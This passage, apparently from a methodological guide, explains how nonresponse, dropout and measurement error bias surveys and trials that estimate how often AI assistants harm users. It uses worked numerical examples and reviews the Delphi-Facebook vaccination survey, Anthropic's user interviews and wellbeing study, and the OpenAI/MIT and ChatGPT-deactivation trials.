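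k can also differ from 1 when nobody reacts to the harm at all. If heavy users of the example assistant answer at 6% and light users at 3%, whether harmed or not, the survey gives 1.9%, because heavy users are more often harmed. The company can correct that part by weighting, since its usage records show who is a heavy user. They don't show who closed the banner out of shame.

### Why harm might change who answers

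*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) gives the standard account of why people agree to take surveys. Each feature of the request, such as the topic, sponsor, length or payment, makes a given person more or less likely to answer. A feature's leverage is the strength of this effect, which varies between people, and its saliency is how much the invitation draws attention to it. In the paper's test, people active in their communities were more willing than others to return a questionnaire when there was no payment. A cash payment, which gave people a reason to answer unrelated to community life, narrowed the gap.

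The theory implies that the same harmed users can raise the estimate under one invitation and lower it under another. The invitation "Help us improve" doesn't mention the harm, so users' feelings about it are unlikely to affect whether they respond. The invitation "Has the assistant affected your relationships?" attracts people with a complaint and may drive away people who are ashamed. A company can measure this effect by showing two invitations to random halves of its sample, followed by identical questions. If the harm rates differ by more than chance would explain, the invitation changed who answered or how they understood the questions.

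People are more likely to answer surveys on topics that interest them, though the effect may be smaller than feared. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), Groves, Presser and Dipko offered surveys on different subjects to groups such as teachers and new parents, and found that the odds of cooperating were roughly 40% higher when the subject matched the group. At the low response rates typical of pop-ups, that corresponds to a k of about 1.4, which would turn 1.5% into 2.1%. This can't be treated as an upper limit, because a user whose life the assistant has disrupted may feel much more strongly about the subject than a teacher does about a survey on schools.

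Users have a grievance only if they know about the harm and blame the product for it. Someone who lost a deposit because the assistant misread a lease probably does both, but someone who has handed over too many decisions to a chatbot may do neither. Anthropic analyzed Claude conversations that undermined users' decision-making and estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject, had the potential for severe disempowerment, in which the AI's influence fundamentally compromises a user's own judgment. Most of the people involved repeatedly sought Claude's guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions. They tended to rate these conversations well, so they have no complaint to report in a survey.

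Shame and distress have the opposite effect, and distrust may too. A user who blames the company for a breakdown has reasons not to describe it on the company's own form, especially if a lawsuit is possible. For users who have left the product, k is zero unless the company contacts them some other way.

Because these forces differ by harm, a survey can rank harms wrongly even if it asks about all of them in the same way. Suppose bad advice and emotional dependence each affect 1.5% of users, and no one has both. If grievance makes users harmed by bad advice twice as likely to respond as other users, and shame makes dependent users half as likely, the company will report about 3% for bad advice and about 0.75% for dependence. It might then assign four times as many people to bad advice, even though the two harms are equally common.

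### What a response rate can predict

A survey's response rate is a weaker guide to its accuracy than many readers assume. In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), Groves and Peytcheva conducted a meta-analysis of 59 studies that had some information about nonrespondents, for example from administrative records or later attempts to reach them. They found that a survey's nonresponse rate was a poor predictor of how biased its estimates were. Much of the variation in bias was between estimates from the same survey, which share a response rate, so one question could be nearly accurate while another was far off.

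This is what we would expect from the odds rule, since k is specific to one harm and the response rate describes the whole survey. In the example, the company receives 600 answers if harmed people respond at the same rate as everyone else and 609 if they are twice as likely to respond. The response rate rises only from 3.00% to 3.05% while the estimated harm rate doubles, so no one could detect the problem from the response rate.

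A response rate is still worth publishing because it shows how much room there is for bias. A reader who knows that 97% of invited people did not respond will ask who they were. Separate response rates for heavy and light users, new and old accounts, or phone and web users would be more useful, because differences between those groups are partial evidence about k.

### Why more answers do not help

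A company with millions of users can respond to these doubts by inviting all of them. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact expression for the error that remains, and Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, applied it to three pandemic surveys. For a population of N people of whom n answer,

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

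Here σ is the standard deviation of the harm in the population, which is larger for a harm that affects half of people than for a rare one. The middle term depends on the share of the population that answered. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between answering and having experienced the harm.

The identity follows from the covariance formula when we replace each person's propensity with 1 if they answered and 0 if they did not. The covariance is then the correlation times the two standard deviations, and dividing the standard deviation of the 1s and 0s by the response rate gives √((N − n) ÷ n).

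Suppose the example company invites all 1,000,000 users, and harmed people are again twice as likely to answer. It receives 30,450 answers and reports 2.96%, plus or minus 0.19 points. The correlation between being harmed and answering is only 0.021, which most researchers would consider negligible, but multiplying it by the middle term (5.64) and σ (0.12) gives an error of nearly 1.5 percentage points. In a simple random sample in which everyone answered, the correlation would typically be around 0.001, or 21 times smaller, because it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the population.

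Bradley and colleagues also convert such an error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally inaccurate on average. It is about 57 for the 609 answers from a sample of 20,000 accounts and about 70 for the 30,450 answers, so collecting 50 times as many answers raised the effective sample size by only about 13.

If the assistant had ten million users and the same response rates, the margin of error would shrink to 0.06 points, but the estimate would still be wrong by nearly 1.5 points. Inviting everyone also uses up users' patience. It would be better to invite a smaller sample and put most of that effort into repeated attempts to reach the people who did not answer.

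### The Facebook vaccination survey

Researchers can rarely calculate ρ, because they need to know the true answer to do so. They could for Covid-19 vaccination in the United States because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. Bradley and colleagues compared those counts with three surveys of US adults.

Delphi-Facebook was the largest of these surveys. Each day Facebook showed an invitation in the news feeds of a random sample of its active users, much as a chatbot might show a pop-up survey. About 250,000 people answered each week, for a total of more than 4.5 million responses between January and May 2021. The question was simple: "Have you had a COVID-19 vaccination?" By mid-May the survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points.

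| Survey | Typical number of answers | Invitation | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

In April the Delphi-Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10, but its margins of error were too small to see on Bradley and colleagues' chart. Axios-Ipsos had about 1,000 responses per wave, and the CDC figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 waves. Its panel came from a random sample of postal addresses, and the polling firm supplied tablets and internet access to people who had no internet at home.

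If about 60% of adults had received a first dose by mid-May, a 17-point overestimate means a survey figure of 77%, and the odds rule puts k at about 2.2. To produce that error, vaccinated adults needed to be only about twice as likely as others to end up in the data. With the same k, a survey would put a harm with a true rate of 1.5% at 3.3%. That error is much smaller in points, but the estimate would be more than double the true rate, whereas the vaccination figure was too high by a little over a quarter.

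Bradley and colleagues traced part of the error to education and race. Adults with no more than a high school education make up 39% of the population, but they were 19% of Delphi-Facebook's respondents in late March and only 21% after weighting, because the weights did not include education. White adults were over-represented by 8 points. Both imbalances raised the vaccination estimate, since people without degrees and people in the under-represented racial groups were less likely to have been vaccinated. But Household Pulse did weight on education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Either respondents differed from nonrespondents of the same education and race, or the error came from some other difference that the weights did not cover.

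The survey's organisers had said that they designed it to compare places, times and groups, and that readers should treat single estimates with caution. Müller and Sedley defended Google's satisfaction surveys in a similar way, arguing that a constant distortion cancels out of a comparison. But the error in this survey grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey overstated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. Comparisons between states became somewhat more accurate over time. On a scale where 1 means that the survey put the states in the same order as the CDC and 0 means no relation, Delphi-Facebook scored 0.31 in March and 0.78 in May.

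These findings carry over only partly to AI companies. Delphi-Facebook's target population was all US adults, but its frame was Facebook's active users, so some of its 17-point miss is coverage error, and ρ does not separate that from nonresponse error. A company that describes only its own users avoids some of the coverage error. The CDC's counts were also imperfect, so Bradley and colleagues repeated their calculations with the counts off by 5% and 10%. A 10% error in a figure of 60% is 6 points, which could account for all of Axios-Ipsos's miss but only about a third of Delphi-Facebook's. Finally, most people remember whether they were vaccinated, but "Has the assistant made you lonelier?" is harder to answer, so a harm survey will usually have more measurement error than Delphi-Facebook did.

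### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's interviews of December 2025 are the largest attempt so far to ask an AI assistant's users about its effects on their lives. Anthropic says it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, and it analysed 80,508 interviews in 70 languages from people in 159 countries. In its launch announcement, it described a narrower frame: people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks earlier, who might see a pop-up invitation. According to Anthropic's privacy notice, the tool did not run on Claude for Work or the API. The interview was open for one week, and in the example assistant about 40% of light users would not return even once in that time.

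The announcement also linked to the interview, so any eligible reader could take part without an invitation. People who follow an AI company's research posts are unlikely to be typical users. Their answers through the link can't be included in a response rate because they weren't responding to an invitation. A company that uses both invitations and a link should count the answers from each separately.

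Anthropic's main text omits the response rate, the number of accounts that saw the pop-up, and the number of interviews Anthropic discarded. Particle.news' *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity* puts the number of interviews received at 112,846. If that is right, analysts removed 32,338 of them, or 29%, during cleaning.

Anthropic gives one of its rules for removal, which was to filter out people who did not answer the question about concerns. Some of them may have run out of time, but others may have had no concerns to report. About 12% of the remaining interviewees mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. If none of the discarded people would have mentioned it, the share among everyone who sent in an interview would be 8.6%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that a cleaning rule can change a harm figure by far more than its margin of error, which is about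 0.2 points for 12% of 80,508 people.

The interviewer asked each person what they would want AI to do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and then how AI might develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then classified the transcripts. Of the people interviewed, 81% said AI had taken a step towards their vision. Their concerns included unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and cognitive atrophy, or loss of skill and independent thinking (16%). About 11% had no concerns. Anthropic also paired five benefits with five opposing harms and recorded whether people had seen each harm firsthand or only expected it.

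| Benefit and opposing harm | Mentioned the benefit | Mentioned the harm | Had seen the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning / cognitive atrophy | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions / unreliability | 22% | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support / emotional dependence | 16% | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time / illusory productivity | 50% | 18% | 17% |
| Economic empowerment / displacement | 28% | 18% | 4% |

The figures in the last column should not be read as prevalence estimates, such as "5% of Claude users have experienced emotional dependence." People were describing AI in general, including other companies' products, and no question specified a time period. "Seen" includes watching it happen to others. Teachers were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to have witnessed cognitive atrophy, presumably in their students. An interviewee who never brought up dependence is counted as not having mentioned it,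 even if they had experienced it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which uses the same interviews, acknowledges that its measures rest on what people happened to mention and recommends checking the findings with structured questions. Even on productivity, which most users could easily discuss, 42% of interviewees gave no clear indication either way.

The opening instructions may have discouraged people from reporting some harms. In *Anthropic Research Study*, a transcript that a participant put online, the interviewer asks people not to share private matters such as health details or identifiable information about others. This protects participants, but someone who followed bad medical advice, or whose marriage suffered, could reasonably take it as a reason to talk about something else.

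Selection could push the same figures up. People not currently working were twice as likely as average to describe some experience of dependence, and they may also find it easier to spare 15 minutes. Selection could also push the figures down, because Anthropic notes that the interviewees were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, so people who quit after a bad experience are scarce or absent. The published results don't show which effect is larger. A true rate of 2.6% would appear as 5% if affected people were twice as likely as others to take part, and so would a true rate of 9.5% if they were half as likely.

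The day after publication, Anthropic corrected "67% of people view AI positively" to refer to 67% of interviewees. It could also compare interviewees' accounts with other eligible accounts by plan, account age and amount of use, since its privacy notice allows it to analyse answers together with account information in anonymised form. This would show how unusual the interviewees were, at least in those respects.

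### Do the linked hopes and fears come from the interview?

Anthropic's most striking result is less exposed to these problems because it concerns a relationship within the sample. People who valued a benefit were also more likely to fear the opposing harm. For emotional support, 16% mentioned the benefit, 12% mentioned the harm and 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% mentioned both. That is about three times the 1.9% (16% of 12%) expected if the two were unrelated.

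One objection is that the interview created the link by asking people for a hope and then for a worry that conflicts with it. Anthropic replied that this should affect all five pairs about equally, but the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 3.0.

But the ratio depends heavily on how common each topic is. Half of the interviewees mentioned saving time, so the ratio for that pair could not exceed 2 even if every person who mentioned the harm had mentioned the benefit too. For emotional support the ceiling is about 6. A fairer test holds the strength of the link constant. Anthropic reports an average correlation of 0.25 between benefit and harm. For two yes-or-no codes with shares a and b,

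ratio = 1 + correlation × √((1 − a)(1 − b) ÷ ab)

If the interview had produced a correlation of 0.25 in every pair, the ratios would be about 1.5 for saving time, 1.6 for decisions, 1.8 for learning, 1.9 for the economic pair and 2.6 for emotional support. A uniform effect would therefore produce most of the variation in the ratios that Anthropic took as evidence against a uniform effect.

The correlations still differ, at 0.16 for the economic pair and, judging from the published percentages, a little over 0.3 for the emotional one. The interview could have produced this difference too, because it need not affect both pairs equally. Someone who has just described AI as a source of comfort can easily think of dependence when asked what would run contrary to that vision. Someone who hopes to start a business has many things to fear besides losing a job to AI, including regulation, competitors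 and unreliable software.

Anthropic's better argument is that people excited about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about someone preventing them from having it, even though one would expect enthusiasts to defend the use they want. A question about obstacles to a vision seems more likely to prompt worry about being denied it. This is some evidence that the fear of dependence was real and already on people's minds, although it covers only one of the five pairs.

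Talkative people could also create correlations between benefits and harms in general, since someone who says more will mention more of both. Anthropic could test for this by checking pairs with no obvious connection, such as emotional support and job displacement. If those are correlated almost as strongly as the related pairs, interview length is a likely explanation. It could also ask a random half of interviewees about their concerns first.

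Neither check would deal with selection, which can produce a link even when the interview itself does not create one. Suppose 16% of all users value emotional support from AI, 12% fear dependence, and the two are unrelated. If people with both feelings are three times as likely as everyone else to agree to a 15-minute interview about AI, interviewees who value emotional support will be 1.9 times as likely to fear dependence as interviewees overall. People with mixed feelings about a technology plausibly have more to say about it. Anthropic would need answers from some of the people who closed the pop-up to find out how much this matters.

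## Paid studies, trials and follow-up waves

Paying participants can bring in some people who would close a pop-up survey, and it lets researchers ask for much more, such as a month of daily tasks or two weeks without AI. But some participants drop out with every extra demand, and those who leave may differ from those who stay in the very thing the study measures.

### Who volunteers and who stays

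To join a paid study, people usually have to belong to a crowdwork site, notice the offer, pass a screening questionnaire and decide the money is worth the trouble. Someone with a well-paid job may not take part for $100. Someone who opens the assistant four times a month may fail a screening question about daily use, and someone who can't get through an evening without it will probably refuse a study that requires them to stop using it.

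People also leave for other reasons. One participant might start a new job and have no time for the surveys, which probably has little to do with harm. Another might decide that she talks to the assistant too much and delete her account, in which case she drops out because of the harm the study was designed to measure.

Attrition works like nonresponse, except that it can happen again at every wave. Suppose 1,000 heavy users of the example assistant join a study, and 60 of them have the harm and never recover. At each of three later waves, 80% of the remaining unharmed participants stay in the study, but only 60% of the remaining harmed ones do.

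| Wave | Unharmed participants | Harmed participants | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 752 | 36 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 602 | 22 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 481 | 13 | 2.6% |

None of the harmed users got better, but a chart of the last column would make it look as if more than half of them did. The company can avoid this mistake by comparing the same people across waves. All 13 harmed people in wave 4 also had the harm in wave 1. This comparison still doesn't show what happened to the 47 harmed people who left, some of whom might have recovered in a real study.

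### What random assignment protects

A randomised trial assigns participants to different versions of a product by chance. The volunteers may be lonelier or keener on AI than other users, but this self-selection doesn't bias the comparison because each group gets about the same mix of volunteers, even in traits that nobody measured. If everyone stays in the trial and the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the versions caused the difference.

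Self-selection limits who the result applies to. Suppose a more engaging voice raises the monthly harm rate by 1 percentage point among light users of the example assistant and by 5 points among heavy users. The average effect across all users is 1.4 points, but a trial in which half of the volunteers are heavy users would find 3 points. The company can use its usage records to correct for the share of volunteers who are heavy users, but not for the share who feel ashamed or lack friends.

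Dropout can also bias the comparison between trial groups. Suppose a trial splits 2,000 heavy users evenly between two equally harmful voices, and 60 of the 1,000 people in each group have the harm by the end. In the first group, 80% of both harmed and unharmed people answer the last survey, and the harm rate among respondents is 6%. In the second group, 80% of unharmed people answer but only 40% of harmed people do, perhaps because they found that voice pushy and quit. That leaves 776 respondents, of whom 24 (3.1%) have the harm, so the second voice appears to cause about half as much harm as the first.

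The two groups in this example kept 80% and 77.6% of their members, which most readers would consider balanced, but similar dropout rates are only weak evidence against bias. Unequal dropout is a warning sign, though one group can lose twice as many people as the other without any bias if those who leave each group resemble those who stay.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers measured their loneliness, contact with other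 people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

The analysis covers 981 people, or about 109 per condition. At the example assistant's rate of 1.5%, each condition would contain one or two harmed people. A trial this size can compare average scores, but it is far too small to compare rates of a rare harm.

The trial reportedly recruited 2,539 people, and its completion rules excluded those who used the product too little. If so, the results leave out 61% of the recruits. The usage figures fit such a rule, since the least active person in the analysis averaged 1.01 minutes a day, just above a round cutoff of one minute.

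A minimum-use rule, which excludes participants who used the chatbot too little, can bias a trial because people decide how much to use the chatbot after they find out which version they have. Someone who finds the neutral voice tedious may stop talking to it and be excluded, which leaves that condition with people who liked it. Someone who notices a growing attachment and cuts down could be excluded too. Researchers usually guard against this by analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, however much they used the product. To do so, they have to keep surveying people who stopped following the instructions until they have their final answers.

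The 981 participants were also unusual ChatGPT users. Only 47% had used its text version at least a few times a week, nearly 70% had never used the voice mode, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. Their average score for emotional dependence near the start was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial can therefore show how an assigned chatbot affects people who mostly have little attachment to one, which is useful for a company launching a voice feature. It is much less informative about people who already talk to ChatGPT every night.

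Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, but this finding is about fairly modest use. It is also a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use the chatbot for longer than the minimum. Lonely people may have talked for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, which helps, but someone whose life was getting worse during the month could both talk more and finish lonelier.

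Adjusting for daily use can bias even the comparison between voice and text. At equal amounts of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But the text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day and the engaging-voice group 6.16. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches typical engaging-voice users with text users who were keener than most of their group. If keen users tend to be more dependent, text will look worse than it is. Comparing the full groups without adjusting for use would avoid this.

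The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, because people can't easily rate their dependence on something they have not yet used. Anyone who quit during that week had no baseline score, and any effect that appeared that week became part of the baseline.

Across all nine conditions, participants became slightly less lonely and also spent less time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out.

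### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. If a participant used a different assistant on a phone, the researchers would know only if the participant admitted it.

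Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being. In their written answers, 42% of the two-week group described better social interactions and another 42% described little or no change. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot.

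The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a crowdwork site, for a trial that involved giving up AI for two weeks, and 625 of them (8%) entered it. Participants had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month, use it as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, and use Chrome as their main browser. They also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, and 2,895 people were. In total, 1,250 people met the criteria and were invited to the first survey, and half of them entered the trial.

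The $40 condition matters most for a study of harm. A person who would want $500 to give up ChatGPT for a week is either getting a lot of value from it or finding it very hard to stop, and the trial excludes both groups. Its participants mostly used AI for practical tasks. A fifth had never used it socially, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

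We can't tell whether the missing people would have benefited more or less. A man who has replaced his friends with ChatGPT might call them again if he lost access, or he might sit alone. There is some evidence that the effect depends on who takes part. Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, though the drop did not vary with daily use. The 15-minute minimum also excludes most occasional users, who make up most of the people harmed by the example assistant.

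The trial lost fewer people than the OpenAI and MIT trial appears to have lost, but it lost them unevenly.

| | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 306 | 319 |
| Answered the survey at the end of the period | 263 (86%) | 237 (74%) |
| Answered two weeks later | 233 (76%) | 209 (66%) |
| Most a participant could earn | $102.25 | $27.96 |

Zhao and colleagues gave the control group a one-day break from AI partly to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but the payments may have made this harder. Everyone could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but the bonus for going without AI was $5.71 in the control group and $80 in the other group, so people in the control group had much less financial reason to stay.

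Dropout alone could have produced the result, even if giving up AI had no effect on loneliness. A simple comparison of the people who finished would still show a fall of 0.10 standard deviations if the 43 people missing from the two-week group had ended up 0.7 standard deviations lonelier than those who stayed, while the people missing from the control group were typical. That gap is large but not absurd, because people who felt miserable without AI had a good reason to quit the study.

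The researchers' model improved on a simple comparison by keeping all 625 people and using whatever answers each had given before leaving. It assumes that data are "missing at random", meaning that people with the same recorded answers and characteristics were equally likely to leave, whatever their later loneliness. The researchers also gave extra weight to finishers who resembled the people who left, and got similar estimates. Both methods fail if people left because of a change that none of their earlier answers captured. But the surveys came every few days, so anyone gradually getting lonelier would usually have reported some of it before leaving. The result seems fairly credible for people willing to stop, and a later section works out how far dropout could move such results.

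Among participants who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the control group followed the rules fully. Dropping the rest could bias the results, because the 49 rule-breakers in the two-week group may be the people who found it hardest to stop using AI. Keeping them probably makes the estimated effect of going without AI too small, but it preserves the randomly assigned groups.

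Two weeks after the trial, people in the two-week group reported less AI use than the control group did, but ChatGPT's usage data showed no significant difference. People may have exaggerated how much they had cut down. However, only 326 people shared their usage data, compared with 442 who answered the questions, and those who shared may have differed from those who didn't.

### How selection can create or hide an association

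Companies often ask about associations, such as whether heavy users are harmed more often than light users. Unrepresentative samples can distort these associations, although analysts who know they have such a sample sometimes assume otherwise. Such distortion can occur in a variant of the example assistant where 5% of light users and 5% of heavy users have the harm, so heavy use makes no difference.

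Light users rarely see the survey and usually ignore it when they do, but those with a complaint are twice as likely to answer as those without one. Heavy users see it often and answer at the same rate whether or not they have experienced the harm.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmed users | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Unharmed people who answer | 17,100 (2%) | 5,700 (6%) |
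| Harmed people who answer | 1,800 (4%) | 300 (6%) |
| Harm rate among respondents | 9.5% | 5.0% |

Among respondents, light users have almost twice the harm rate of heavy users. A company could claim that frequent use protects people, based entirely on truthful answers. Weighting light and heavy users to their true shares would not correct the error, because it is within each group.

The odds rule for nonresponse explains the size of the distortion. Each group has its own k, the number of times as likely harmed people are to answer, so dividing the odds for heavy users by the odds for light users gives

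observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (k for heavy users ÷ k for light users)

Here the true odds ratio is 1, k is 1 for heavy users and 2 for light users, and the observed odds ratio is 0.5.

Nonresponse does not change the odds ratio if k is the same in both groups. This happens when each person's probability of responding is the product of one factor that depends only on use and another that depends only on harm. Suppose heavy users are three times as likely to answer as light users, and harm doubles the chance in both groups, giving response rates of 2% and 4% for light users and 6% and 12% for heavy users. Respondents then show 9.5% harm in both groups. The survey greatly overstates prevalence but correctly finds no association between harm and use. For the same reason, deliberately oversampling heavy users, as OpenAI did in its pop-up survey, does not by itself distort the odds ratio.

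This protection applies only to the odds ratio. In the original example, where 1% of light users and 6% of heavy users have the harm, doubling the chance that harmed people answer would raise the survey estimates to 2.0% and 11.3%. The odds ratio would stay at 6.3, but the gap between the groups would grow from 5 percentage points to more than 9.

Selection can also hide a real association. If the true rates are still 1% among light users and 6% among heavy users, harmed light users might be three times as likely to answer as unharmed light users because they are annoyed. Harmed heavy users might be half as likely to answer as unharmed heavy users because they are ashamed or attached to the assistant. The survey would then find rates of 2.9% among light users and 3.1% among heavy users, almost erasing the sixfold difference.

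Analysts can't check the product rule from the respondents alone, because they also need to know how many harmed people in each group didn't respond. At best, they can judge whether the harm would plausibly affect participation in the same way for both groups. Annoyance at bad advice might, but emotional dependence probably affects heavy and light users' participation differently, because dependence is more closely connected to the product in a heavy user's life.

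### Anthropic's wellbeing study

This problem bears directly on the main finding of Anthropic's December 2026 study of Claude users. The study found that users' wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to usage records. It asked about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships.

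Time spent on Claude.ai, active days and the number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four scores, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the 47-page report. Intentionality, which measures whether people use AI deliberately and feel in control of it, correlated with all four: self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17).

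The lack of a link between amount of use and scores could be real, but we would also expect to see it if heavy users who were doing badly stayed away from the study. Even the heaviest users, the top 1%, did not have significantly lower scores, but there were few of them. If this means the top 1% of the sample, it is about 22 people, and at the example assistant's rate for heavy users, one or two of them would be harmed. The records also cover only Claude, so a person who spends two hours a day on ChatGPT and five minutes on Claude counts as a light user.

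The comparison is also somewhat biased against amount of use, because usage came from records while intentionality and wellbeing both came from participants' own ratings. Some people give high ratings to everything. When the researchers adjusted for this tendency, intentionality's links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but its links with capability and life satisfaction weakened. The remaining links could run in either direction. People who feel isolated may use AI out of habit, and habitual use may leave them more isolated.

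凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) calls the study's participants active, paying users, though this could be a garbled reference to participants whom the study paid. If they were subscribers, the results leave out people on the free plan, and subscribers have presumably decided that Claude is worth paying for. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, questioned whether the sample supports general conclusions.

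The 624 people in the September survey are 28% of the March group. That is the response rate only if Anthropic invited everyone back. If it invited 1,000 people, for example, the response rate was 62%, and the rest of the loss came from Anthropic's choice of whom to invite. Choosing people at random would just make the sample smaller, but inviting only those still using Claude would exclude anyone who had quit because of a harm.

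Self-rated capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and the other three scores did not change significantly. Both averages come from the same 624 people, so the fall can't be the result of capable people leaving between the surveys. But the 1,568 people without a September answer may have changed differently. If their capability rose by 0.04 points on average, the March group as a whole did not decline. If their capability fell by 0.18, the whole group's decline was 0.15 points, rather than the published 0.09.

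The average also doesn't show how many people were affected. Everyone's score could have dropped very slightly, or one person in eleven could have dropped a full point while nobody else changed. The second case would matter much more in a study of harm, and counting the people whose score fell by a point or more would help distinguish the two.

Among people aged 18 to 24, capability fell by 0.27 points, three times the overall decline. Many people of that age start a course or a new job in September, and being a beginner could lower their confidence. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so it can't separate the effect of the season from the effect of Claude. The deactivation trial avoided this problem because both of its groups went through the same weeks. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in people's use of Claude explained the decline, which is mild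 evidence against the simplest worry, that more use directly lowers confidence.

凤凰网 reports that the company lists survivorship bias among the study's limits. The company could measure part of this bias because it has March answers from both the people who left and those who stayed. If the leavers already had lower capability or intentionality in March, the September results probably look too favourable. If participants agreed, the company could also use usage records to tell which leavers had stopped using Claude by September and which had only ignored the survey.

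Even with a perfect match in March, a follow-up of this size would include very few harmed people. Of 578 participants interviewed about relationships, 5% (about 29 people) said that AI had brought friction or distance into theirs. If 28% of those people came back in September, the company could ask only about eight whether the trouble had passed.

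## How the way of asking and careless answers change the result

Even if a company invited every user and all of them answered, its figure could still be wrong, because people misread questions, forget things, hide things and click at random. These errors distort estimates of rare harms more than estimates of satisfaction. The example assistant has about 66 unharmed users for every harmed one, so if a few in every hundred unharmed users wrongly report harm, their reports can outnumber all the true ones.

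### Four steps to an answer

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) write in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* that the most widely accepted model of how people answer survey questions has four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Suppose an assistant helped a man write an insurance claim, the insurer rejected it, and he now sees a pop-up that asks, "In the past month, has advice from the assistant caused you any harm?" He has to decide whether "harm" covers a rejected claim. He has to remember the claim, which he sent three weeks ago, and connect it with the assistant. Then he has to judge whether the assistant was to blame, since the insurer might have rejected any version. Finally, he has to choose an answer, and he may choose "no" to avoid admitting that he trusted a chatbot with the form.

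Interrupting a user with a survey mainly affects what they remember. If the pop-up appears while they are finishing a report, they will spend a few seconds on it, probably forget an earlier harm and click "no". If the assistant has just made a mistake in that report, they may click "yes" because of that. Surveys shown in the middle of a task will therefore tend to miss older harms and over-count problems from the last few minutes. Surveys shown at the start of a session, or after a long pause, give people more time to think.

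Mood mainly affects judgment. A user who feels at one in the morning that the assistant has made her lonelier may dismiss the idea at lunch. Such moods roughly cancel out in an average score, but not in a yes-or-no question about a rare harm. Suppose a passing mood makes 2% of the example assistant's harmed users and 2% of its unharmed users answer wrongly. Then 300 harmed users say no, 19,700 unharmed users say yes, and the reported rate of harm rises from 1.5% to 3.4%. Mood has less effect on answers about events, such as whether the user cancelled plans with a friend to keep talking to the assistant, than on answers about feelings.

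Knowing who is asking also affects how users answer. When the company that built the product asks about harm, some users will think it wants bug reports. Others will understand the question but adjust their answer to influence what the company does. A user who relies on the assistant for companionship may hide it, worried that the company will make the assistant colder if enough people report dependence. A user who wants a refund has an incentive to overstate harm. The company can only guess at the net effect until it tests it, for example by having a university put the same questions to a random half of the people who agree to take part.

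People may be even more guarded when their answers are linked to their accounts. They withhold or misstate sensitive facts when they worry about privacy and repercussions, a problem that *Disclose with Care* (2026) tries to reduce with privacy controls for interview chatbots. A signed-in user might worry that the company will restrict the account or have to hand over the answers in a lawsuit. An anonymous form would ease these worries, but the company would lose the link to usage records, which it needs for weighting. As a compromise, an outside researcher could hold the key that connects answers to accounts, and the company could explain this in a sentence in the invitation.

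### Question order and lists

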